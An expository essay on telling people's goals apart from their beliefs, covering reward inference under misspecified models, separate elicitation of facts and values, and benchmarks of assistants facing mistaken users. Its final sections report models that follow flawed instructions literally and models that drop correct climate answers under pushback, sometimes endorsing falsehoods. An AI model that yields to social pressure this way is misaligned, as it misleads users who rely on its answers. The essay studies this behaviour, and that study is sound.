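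Once the program has T, it can help someone without knowing their final goal. When the person presses a button, the program uses T to work out where they expect to go next, then takes the action that will really bring them closest to that result. It can also learn their reward function by using T instead of the real physics to interpret their behaviour.

The researchers tested the second use on a simulated person in a seven-by-seven grid whose controls were mixed up, so that the button they thought moved them left might move them down. A standard method that assumed the person understood the controls failed to learn the right rewards, but it succeeded when given the learned T. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach. The two-stage approach seems to have done better mainly because the goals were known when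 it learned the person's beliefs. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work without known goals, but that the person's beliefs would then usually be too hard to learn.

They tested the first use on 12 people, who each played 45 games of Lunar Lander with help and 45 without. With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The players also rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

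| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

Help had a large effect on whether players felt the game did what they intended, and a smaller, statistically insignificant effect on whether it did what they pressed.

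The T that best explained the players' actions was a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one, but the players may not have believed the game was that slow. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might help anyone with ordinary reactions, whatever they believe about gravity. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to work out. The distinction hardly affects how a program should steer the lander, but a tutor would need to know whether the players misunderstand gravity before deciding to explain it.

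The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, so it is better suited to someone who still finds the controls confusing after practice than to someone who is learning quickly. In its continuous tasks, it described those beliefs with at most seven adjustable numbers, far fewer than a person's beliefs about an orchard would need.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, used joint inference to estimate both people's reward function and their beliefs about a robot from their ratings of it. Such ratings can reflect a false idea of what the robot can do. For example, someone might give a rough path a low rating because a sturdy robot looks fragile. The exact calculation was too complicated, so they used variational inference, which looks for the closest match among simpler probability distributions. They ran a simulation and a user study in which the robot's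 appearance gave people a false impression of it. They report that their method recovered people's true preferences, where earlier methods could have got them completely wrong.

This result for simultaneous estimation is better than the one Reddy and colleagues obtained, but the two tests are hard to compare because one used ratings of a robot's behaviour and the other used a person's own actions. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports evidence that feedback from real people reflects their beliefs about how an environment works as well as what they want.

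### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods rely on a model of how goals and beliefs lead to actions. Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer with the wrong model can infer the wrong goals. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they like walking. If someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work, they may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill or want its side effects. A program that doesn't account for forgetting might conclude that a person who keeps resetting their passwords enjoys resetting them.

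They also simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so an observer who assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident after six days that she doesn't care about it. When she finally does it, this observer concludes that her choices were mostly noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. An observer who allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

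Steinhardt and Evans argue that the model that best predicts a person's behaviour can be the wrong one. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that correctly identifies their goal but contains a few small errors might do worse. But if a shortcut to the goal appeared, the first model would fail badly, because it would predict that the person ignores the shortcut.

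A more detailed record might show that the simpler model is wrong, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who do it for fun. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but warn that a model closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict better. Their example is language modelling, where programs that treated sentences as just sequences of words had outperformed programs built on grammatical structure.

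### How much a small error matters

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about their goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it may not. Their theorem covers problems where actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward function is far from the inferred one.

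In the proof, this person has a strange quirk. Suppose that actions run from 0 to 1 and the person's reward function makes them prefer low numbers, but they are also strongly drawn to a very narrow range of actions next to 1. The range is so narrow that the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. However, if the one action in the data falls within that range, the observer will infer that they prefer high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the data exactly.

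Their second theorem gives conditions under which errors stay small:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving it halves the limit on the error. The theorem has two main conditions: the data must single out one reward function as the best fit, and the choice probabilities must be strongly log-concave, with strength c. The second condition means roughly that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make that action more attractive.

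Many ordinary choices meet the second condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple choice that doesn't. In a three-by-three grid, moving up is best when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

For false beliefs about what actions do, they also show that

average divergence ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and Δ is the largest gap between the probabilities the person believes and those the observer assumes they believe. The limit shrinks in proportion to Δ, but it can be very loose when distant rewards matter. With γ = 0.98, as in their grid experiments, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies everything else by 2,500.

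In the experiments, errors stayed well within this limit. Simulated people underestimated a 30% chance of slipping in a grid or misjudged the thrusters in Lunar Lander, and small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also trained a program to imitate 10 real players, who tended not to allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. In every case, though, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and a reward function with many parts leaves more room for error.

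In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which behaviour is better, while a reward function with tiny values has almost the same numbers as its opposite, which ranks behaviours in reverse. They instead measure distance by how differently two reward functions rank all possible behaviours. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the reverse ranking, and 0.5 means the rankings are roughly unrelated.

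By this measure, no distance below 0.5 is guaranteed if the observer is at all wrong about what the person thinks actions do, or about how much the person discounts the future. This holds for all three standard models of how people choose.

A version of Skalse and Abate's example shows why. A person walking on a grid thinks that the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right will take them straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. The person might have either of these reward functions:

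| Where the step takes them | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under the second function, the person expects a step to the right to be worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, the same as under the first. A step to the left is worth −1 under both, and a step up or down is worth 0, so the person will behave the same way whichever function they have. But if the floor is actually dry, going right is best under the first function and going left is best under the second. An assistant that knows the floor is dry could therefore take the person in the wrong direction.

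Hong and colleagues' second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate reply that this is rarely true. However, few people who like moving diagonally right would dislike moving straight right. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out odd reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is kept. They also suggest studying how likely large errors are, since their theorems show only that such errors are possible.

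In some cases the error stays small. For two of the standard models, it stays below a chosen size exactly when the person behaves as the assumed model would predict for some reward function within that distance of the true one. A mistake about how noisy the person's choices are meets this condition. An observer who thinks the person is more careless than they are will overestimate how strong the person's preferences are, but will still rank behaviours correctly.

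The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One bounds the average error when the data can single out a reward function, and the other examines what an observer can guarantee when almost any reward function is possible. The kitchen assistant is closer to the first case because it considers only tea and coffee. Lowering the chance that the person knows the cupboards from 0.8 to 0.7 changes its estimate for tea moderately, from 0.63 to 0.5.

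### Keeping track of what someone has seen

An assistant can also estimate a person's beliefs from what they have had a chance to see, without relying on their choices. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a system that does this for a household robot. The robot keeps one map of where it thinks objects are and another of where it thinks the person believes they are. When it sees the person, it uses their hips and shoulders to estimate which way they are facing, and works out the route they probably took since it last saw them. It then updates the second map with what they should have seen on the way.

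They tested it in a simulated house where most of the objects had been moved while the simulated person was out. The robot followed the person through the rooms for about a minute. On average, its estimate of where the person thought an object was was off by 0.36 metres. Faults in the simulator caused more than a third of this error. Giving the robot perfect information about the objects and the person's pose and route did not improve the result, so better cameras alone would probably not help much.

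Kolb and colleagues then had the robot choose which misplaced objects to mention before the person began an activity such as cooking. A language model picked the objects relevant to the activity from those the person seemed to be wrong about. When it considered each object separately and reasoned step by step, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it considered the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its choices were relevant. These figures measure how well the model judged relevance, not whether the person was really mistaken.

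The simulated person noticed and remembered everything in view, which real people do not. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a real robot but did not measure its accuracy there. They know of no dataset that records what people are aware of in a realistic home or workplace, so the 0.36 metres may be optimistic for a real household.

Evidence of this kind could still help tell goals and beliefs apart, because it doesn't depend on what the person wants. Suppose the kitchen assistant saw someone swap the tea and coffee while the person was out, and lowered its estimate of the chance that the person knows which cupboard holds which from 0.8 to 0.1. After the same walk to the tea cupboard, the assistant would then put the probability that the person wants tea at under 0.05, and it could point out the right cupboard before they opened the wrong one.

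## Asking about facts and values separately

If an assistant cannot tell the two growers apart by watching them, it can ask them. Both will pay up to 5 for frost protection. Suppose the assistant asks what protection would be worth if frost were certain, and the commercial grower says 100 while the hobby grower says 20. It then asks how likely frost is tonight, and the commercial grower says 5% while the hobby grower says 25%.

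The first question fixes the chance of frost, so the answers differ only because the growers value the crop differently. The second leaves out the crop and measures how likely each grower thinks frost is. One question would be enough in principle, because each grower's choices already show that the two numbers multiply to 5. Asking both provides a check. If a grower answers 100 and 25% but refuses protection at a price of 10, at least one of those answers doesn't match what guides the grower's decisions.

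### How the questions can fail

The value question has to specify every relevant fact, including whether protection works. Otherwise, a commercial grower who thinks the sprinklers have a 30% chance of saving the crop would answer 30 instead of 100, and the assistant would underestimate the value of the crop. The answer is also hypothetical, because nobody can arrange a certain frost, and the grower loses nothing by answering carelessly.

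Even a careful answer can mislead if money is worth more in some circumstances than in others. The hobby grower described earlier feels every gain and loss less strongly after a frost, and so makes the same choice as the commercial grower on every bet. This grower would also say 100, because after a frost both the money and the crop matter less. The assistant can avoid this problem by stating a probability below 100%. If it asks both growers to suppose that the chance of frost is 50%, the commercial grower will pay up to 50 and this hobby grower only about 14, since the hobby grower might have to pay on a mild night, when money matters more.

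The probability question has different weaknesses. The grower may be badly calibrated, meaning that events they call 5% likely don't happen about 5% of the time. This doesn't matter if the assistant only wants to know what the grower believes, because a mistaken 5% may be the belief it is trying to find. But many people use "5%" loosely to mean "unlikely", and a grower who says it may act as if the chance were 1% or 10%.

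People may also have a reason to misreport. A grower who wants a business partner to agree to new sprinklers might exaggerate the danger. The usual remedy is to pay people for accuracy, often with a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Honesty then pays best for someone who cares only about the average payment and values money equally in every state. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows that it does not pay best for someone with a stake in the event:

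reported odds = believed odds × (worth of money if the event happens / worth of money if it doesn't)

The hobby grower who values money differently depending on the weather believes that the odds of frost are 1 to 3. Money is worth 1/5 to this grower after a frost and 19/15 after a mild night, so the most profitable report is odds of 1 to 19, or 5%. A payment meant to reward honesty would therefore lead this grower to give the same answer as the commercial grower.

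### Asking about a proxy

Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else, called a proxy, that is connected to the event but in which the person has no separate stake. In the main example, a man has Guillain-Barré syndrome, which has left him paralysed, and a researcher wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. Money would be worth more to her if he did. He is eligible for a drug trial that gives half its patients the drug and half a placebo. The proxy is which of the two he receives, and it must meet four conditions:

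- Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he received.
- Some result of the proxy leaves her original belief unchanged. Here, learning that he had received the placebo would tell her nothing new about his chances.
- She accepts the publicly known odds, which are 50%.
- She thinks the proxy is related to his recovery. With more than two possible states, her answers for the different states must also be linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted combination of the others.

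The researcher can then work out her belief in four steps:

1. Ask how likely it is that he received the drug, supposing that he recovers. She says 80%.
2. Ask the same question supposing that he stays paralysed. She says 40%.
3. Find the chance of recovery, p, that fits these answers with the known 50%. Since 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.5, p is 0.25.
4. Consider only the cases in which he received the placebo. The chance that he received it and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.10, her original belief.

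The researcher can safely pay her for accuracy in the first two steps. She earns money for each answer only if the state it is conditional on occurs, and within that state a dollar is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo.

The result can differ greatly from what her other choices suggest. In Tsakas's example, she is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she gave him a 90% chance of recovery. If she instead gives him a 10% chance, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

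Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in economics. An economist who wants to know how much schooling raises wages cannot assume that people who stay in school are otherwise like those who leave, so the economist looks for something that changes how long people stay in school but does not otherwise affect their wages. Both methods still require an assumption, but the researcher chooses the instrument or proxy to make that assumption easier to defend. Traditional choice data cannot confirm the first three conditions for a proxy, so these still rest on common sense. If the first condition holds, the researcher can test the fourth.

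A researcher can also build a proxy. To question the hobby grower, the assistant could collect predictions from several forecasters and put a red ball in an urn for each one who predicts frost and a green ball for each one who doesn't. It then adds equal numbers of meaningless red and green balls. Suppose it draws a red ball and tells the grower that half the red balls represent real forecasts. The grower thinks this ball has a two-thirds chance of representing a real forecast if there is a frost, and a two-fifths chance if there isn't. The same four steps give the grower's original belief, a 25% chance of frost.

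The method needs accurate answers to questions that many people find confusing. If the wife had said 45% instead of 40% in the second step, her inferred belief would have fallen from 10% to about 6%. The method therefore seems better suited to a careful survey than to a conversation about sprinklers. In that conversation, a plain question and a comparison with the grower's past choices will usually have to be enough.

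### The Denver police bullets

In 1974, the Denver police department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets. Its chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which were said to flatten on impact and so be better at stopping a person from firing back and less likely to ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. One proposed law was an *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974).

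In *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe how the dispute became stuck. Both sides argued for or against particular bullets and found ballistics experts to support them. This mixed up the question of what a bullet should accomplish with the question of what each bullet would do. Policy makers were judging ballistics, which they weren't qualified to do, while ballistics experts were making policy and doing it poorly.

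In a study published in *Science* in 1976, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked about values and facts separately. They first asked the policy makers which effects of a bullet mattered to them. There were three: how well it stopped a person from firing back, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each effect. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three effects equally and combined the weights with the experts' ratings to score each bullet.

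They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the department's standard one and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it.

This was a favourable case, because the new bullet was better than the old one on all three counts. Someone who cared only about protecting officers and someone who cared only about bystanders would both have preferred it, so they didn't have to agree on the weights. Separating facts from values revealed an option that people had overlooked while arguing over hollow-point bullets. If every effective bullet had also been more dangerous, the city would have had to decide how much danger to accept, which better ratings could not have settled.

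The choice among the new bullets did depend on the weights, and equal weights are less neutral than they seem. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded. If those ratings rose and fell together, giving each a third of the weight gave two-thirds to nearly a single measure of danger. Dhami and Mumpower also admire Hammond's work, and their account is sympathetic. The city's acceptance of the bullet shows that the procedure ended the dispute but not that the experts' ratings were right.

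### Plans, predictions and outcomes

An AI developer who collects human judgements can similarly separate facts from values by choosing what people judge. The table shows three choices for the frost example.

| What the person judges | Example | Beliefs that affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Run the sprinklers tonight, or leave them off | How likely frost is, whether sprinklers work, how well the assistant will run them |
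| Predicted outcomes | Pay 10 and keep the crop, or pay nothing and face a 25% chance of losing it | Whether the prediction is right, and what will happen afterwards |
| Fully described outcomes | The crop survived and cost 10 to protect, or it froze and protection cost nothing | Anything the description leaves out, such as whether buyers will return next year |

When protection costs 10, the commercial grower rejects the plan to run the sprinklers. The answer to the second question depends on how much the grower trusts the prediction. If the grower takes a weighted average of their own 5% and the assistant's 25%, they will favour protection once the assistant's estimate gets more than a quarter of the weight. In the third case, the grower clearly prefers the surviving crop.

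A preference between two outcomes shows only which one a grower ranks higher, and both growers would choose the surviving crop. To learn how much the crop matters to each, the developer can ask how likely its loss would have to be for protection to be worth 10. The commercial grower would say 10% and the hobby grower 50%.

Asking people about fully described outcomes reveals their values most clearly, but it removes their knowledge along with their mistakes. The developer then needs someone else's beliefs to work out which plan leads to which outcome. If those beliefs come from an assistant that overestimates the risk of frost, which is really only 5%, the assistant will waste money on protection. The grower would have used a better forecast to judge the plan, perhaps based on years of experience with that land.

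A developer who asks about both plans and outcomes can compare the answers. If the grower values the crop at 100 and still rejects protection that costs 10, the grower must think protection has less than a 10% chance of saving the crop. The developer can then find out whose forecast is better. If the developer can wait for the outcome or simulate it, they can also use the hindsight feedback described earlier.

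### Preferences formed by the question

All of this assumes that the grower has a value for the crop before anyone asks. Psychologists have found that people often form preferences while answering, and that the wording affects the result. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". If the grower says 100 today but would have said 60 yesterday, the inferred belief changes too. For a grower who will pay up to 5, the first answer implies a belief that the chance of frost is 5%, and the second implies about 8%.

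Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a serious problem for the human ratings used to train chatbots. They distinguish constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot, from "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no preference. In one dataset, the same person rated an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, of harmfulness ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

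Such extremes were not typical. When people rated requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange, and labelled 57% of them non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences. These last two percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, and the labels depended heavily on the researchers' view of whether the content gave people any basis for a preference.

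The reactor ratings may also differ because someone who knows little about reactors recognised the danger in the first request but took the second for ordinary engineering. That person could have a stable wish to prevent a disaster and still give ratings 100 points apart, because the two wordings led to different beliefs about what would happen. Asking "What would happen if someone followed these instructions?" could distinguish a difference in beliefs from a preference that changed with the wording.

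Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions at different times, in different words and in a different order, and checking whether people take consistent positions on related questions. They do not conclude that developers should abandon human feedback. An unstable answer may still contain information, since someone who prefers one option in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it.

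Consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones, though. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test while answering different questions.

In the harm dataset, people with below-average inconsistency gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent people also changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But part of the pattern could arise simply because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent. The researchers leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent people would produce a better reward model.

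### Values inside the facts

The Denver procedure also assumes that experts can report facts without bringing in values. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they cannot. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so a scientist who accepts the claim has to decide how much doubt is tolerable, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We can accept more doubt about whether a belt buckle is sound than about whether a drug is free of poison.

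An obvious reply is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to accept. A forecaster who says "there will be no frost" has judged how much risk a grower can take. Reporting a 5% chance of frost instead seems to leave that judgement to the grower.

In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) doubts that this removes the values. Without an agreed rule for turning evidence into probabilities, recommending a particular probability is itself a decision, and so is choosing which simplifications to put in a model. Winsberg accepts that facts and values are different but thinks people can hardly ever separate them in practice. If you ask an expert whether you have time to cross the road before a truck arrives, the answer combines an estimate of when it will arrive with a view of how bad being hit would be for you. The expert may not be able to say how much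 each contributed.

This is a strong argument against expecting a perfectly value-free forecast, but an assistant can often manage with an imperfect one. If a cautious forecaster reports 8% when a less cautious one would have said 5%, the commercial grower should still refuse protection at a price of 10. If the cautious forecaster reported 12% instead, the grower would buy protection only because of the forecaster's caution. The objection therefore matters most when the stakes are high, the evidence is thin and the decision is close.

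Some words describe and evaluate at the same time, such as "friendship", which Thacher (2014) discusses in *Perils of Value Neutrality*. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that scientists can judge whether something meets a standard without endorsing the standard, just as they can find that an animal is anaemic without deploring it. Thacher answers that this only shows that value-free science is logically possible. Medical researchers would be doing bad medical research if they chose an arbitrary definition of anaemia that might not identify anything bad for a patient.

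"Frost damage" has the same problem. An apple with a blemished skin may be worthless to a grower who sells fresh fruit but fine for one who makes juice. The assistant could avoid the term by forecasting the share of buds that will die, but it still needs the grower to say how large a share matters. This is why it made sense for Hammond and Adelman to have the policy makers choose the effects that mattered before the experts rated them.

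Choosing what to measure also leaves things out. A report from the US National Academies describes the argument that many dangers can be measured in principle, but people's values determine which ones they define as risks and measure. Someone in Denver might have feared that a more effective bullet would make officers more willing to shoot, but none of the three effects covered that fear. The remedy is to let people object to the list of questions as well as answer them. Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard have explored a similar idea, in which scientists directly involve the people affected in choosing methods.

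### Reading disagreement among annotators

Developers often have several annotators label or rate the same material. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that the right response to disagreement depends on the task. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, there is one correct answer, and disagreement is noise to remove. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs, and the developer should preserve their disagreement as information. Many tasks, such as saying what an ambiguous picture shows, fall between the two.

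They also warn against forcing agreement. In one study of violence on television, researchers developed such detailed rules that their annotators agreed closely, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have accepted.

Kraus and Kroll's advice is incomplete when annotators disagree about consequences. Suppose two annotators give careful, honest and stable ratings of the advice "leave the sprinklers off tonight". The first calls it good because they expect a mild night, and the second calls it harmful because they expect a hard frost. They disagree about the weather, so their disagreement is neither noise nor a difference in values. A developer who preserved both ratings as personal preferences could end up with an assistant that gives the first annotator worse frost warnings, as if that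 annotator didn't mind losing crops.

The developer can ask both annotators what they expect to happen and how bad it would be. If their expectations differ, weather records and better forecasts can help. If they agree about the weather but one would lose a livelihood and the other a hobby, the assistant should advise them differently, and an average of their ratings might suit neither. If they understood "harmful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question. Asking every annotator about every item would be expensive, so the developer could start with a sample of the items on which they disagree most. The sample should also include a few items on which they agree, because two annotators may give the same rating when their differences in belief and value cancel out, as they did for the two growers.

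## How current assistants respond when a request rests on a mistake

When people ask an AI assistant for something, the request depends on both their goals and their beliefs, which they don't usually state separately. For example, a programmer might get an error because Python can't find a package, conclude that the package is missing, and ask the assistant to reinstall it. If the package is actually installed in a different Python environment (a separate collection of installed packages) from the one running the code, reinstalling it won't fix the error.

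*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show what good help involves. The assistant needs three abilities, and a model can have one without the others. It has to notice that the programmer is wrong about the package, serve the programmer's goal of working code by switching to the other environment, and keep its correct answer if the programmer then insists that the package is missing.

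### Flawed instructions in real coding sessions

Ruan and colleagues began with SWE-Chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They removed repetitive conversations, picked 100 of the longer ones at random, and asked experienced software engineers to judge the instructions. In 53 sessions the instruction was complete and correct. In 24 it left out something necessary, in 14 it contained an error, and in 9 it did both.

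Following the instruction literally would not have finished the task in any of the 47 flawed cases, and in 19 of them it could not have worked at all. The agents still followed it literally in 22 cases. In another 16, they asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken framing. In the remaining 9 (19.1%), they recognised the problem and acted on it.

With only 47 cases, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. The sample also included only sessions of more than eight turns, which probably contain more trouble than short ones, since users whose problems are solved at once have little reason to continue. Some of the flawed instructions only left something out, and just 23 of the 100 sessions had an instruction with an actual error. The engineers attributed 25 of the 47 flawed instructions to the user's limited view of the project, 17 to the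 user's preferences, experience or expertise, and 5 to neither.

### What BASIS measures

For a more controlled test, Ruan and colleagues built 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a false belief. Of these, 120 concern personal preferences, 100 education, 100 software and 70 cultural knowledge. A language model wrote the scenarios from existing datasets and added a ten-turn history to each. In one, a Western home cook tries to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock concentrate. InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together, while GPT-5 explained the mistake and described a better way to prepare the paste.

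The tested model sees the request, what the user has observed, and between zero and ten turns of history. It doesn't see the true state of affairs. Ruan and colleagues score how well it identifies the user's belief, the user's background and a solution, and they compare two settings:

- In the separate setting, the model gets three independent prompts. The one for the solution simply asks it to help the user.
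- In the inference-guided setting, a single prompt tells the model to infer the user's belief and background and to use them in its solution.

Each score is the percentage of items on a checklist that the response covers. The table averages the published scores over the four subjects.

| Model | Belief, separate | Solution, separate | Solution, guided | Solution, guided, ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
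| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.0 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26.2 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

In the separate setting, every model did better at describing the user's false belief than at solving the user's problem. The two scores come from different checklists, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. The solution scores from the two settings are easier to compare, because the models had the same information about the user in both. Telling the models to infer the user's beliefs first raised GPT-5.6 Sol's solution score by 13.04 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 11.61. The other four gained between about 2 and 6 points on average, though Claude Sonnet 5's score on personal preferences fell from 31.9 to 27.5.

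A longer history helped much more than the instruction did. This result may overstate how well the models would do with real users, because the scenarios are synthetic. A second language model scored each history, partly on whether it pointed to one particular false belief. The researchers regenerated histories that scored poorly, so the clues are clearer than those real users leave.

The scores also depend on AI judges. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the checklists, and Qwen3.8-27B marked the responses, including its own. Human experts agreed with its marks on 83% to 87% of a sample, so the marking is probably not the main problem. But the judge gives credit only for what a response states explicitly. A model told to work out the user's mistake may be more likely to spell it out, which could account for some of the 13 points.

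I think the biggest limitation of BASIS is that the user is mistaken in every scenario. An assistant that distrusted every user would not score any worse, but it would be very annoying to a programmer whose package really was missing.

### Recognising a belief as a belief

To notice a user's false belief, an assistant has to recognize both that the statement is false and that the user believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested the second ability in language models by checking whether they would confirm that a user held a belief the user had just stated. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

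The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it.

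Newer models handled false beliefs much better when the belief was someone else's than when it was the user's own. With sentences such as "Mary believes that…", a false belief reduced their accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models, so they could evidently represent false beliefs.

This is an odd thing to ask an assistant, and a user who says something false may well want to be corrected, but the false belief is also useful information. A doctor may need to know what a patient wrongly believes to treat them. If a grower says "I believe it will stay mild tonight", that explains why the grower has turned down frost protection. An assistant that only corrects the forecast could still conclude that the grower doesn't care about the crop.

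### Keeping a correct answer under pressure

The models in that experiment were too quick to correct people. But models often abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

In a study for their November 2026 report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, researchers from UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, then presented fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), and some agreed with falsehoods, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, before the researchers had given any reason to doubt them.

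The eight-in-ten figure is a share of the changed answers, not of all the correct ones. Das reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. The models must have given up at least that share of their correct answers. For example, a model that started at 90% and fell by 33 points would have lost at least about 37% of its correct answers.

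Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report does not break these results down by model. Illingworth ran a similar test on three popular assistants, using three false claims about climate change and the same three kinds of pressure. None of them changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept saying that the claims were false, while the free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The 27 conversations are too few for a reliable measurement, but they suggest that the UNESCO average may hide large differences between products.

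### Six ways to disagree

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what models do when challenged and distinguishes six kinds of challenge.

| Challenge | What the user disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." |
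| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Whether it fits what the field accepts | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Role | The model's right to give advice | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| Accountability | Whether the advice is responsible | "That advice could cause real harm." |

One study challenged 14 models on questions of fact, explanation and advice in seven subjects, using mild, medium and strong versions of each challenge. An AI judge labelled each of the 32,340 replies for what happened to the original claim, whom the model treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it gave.

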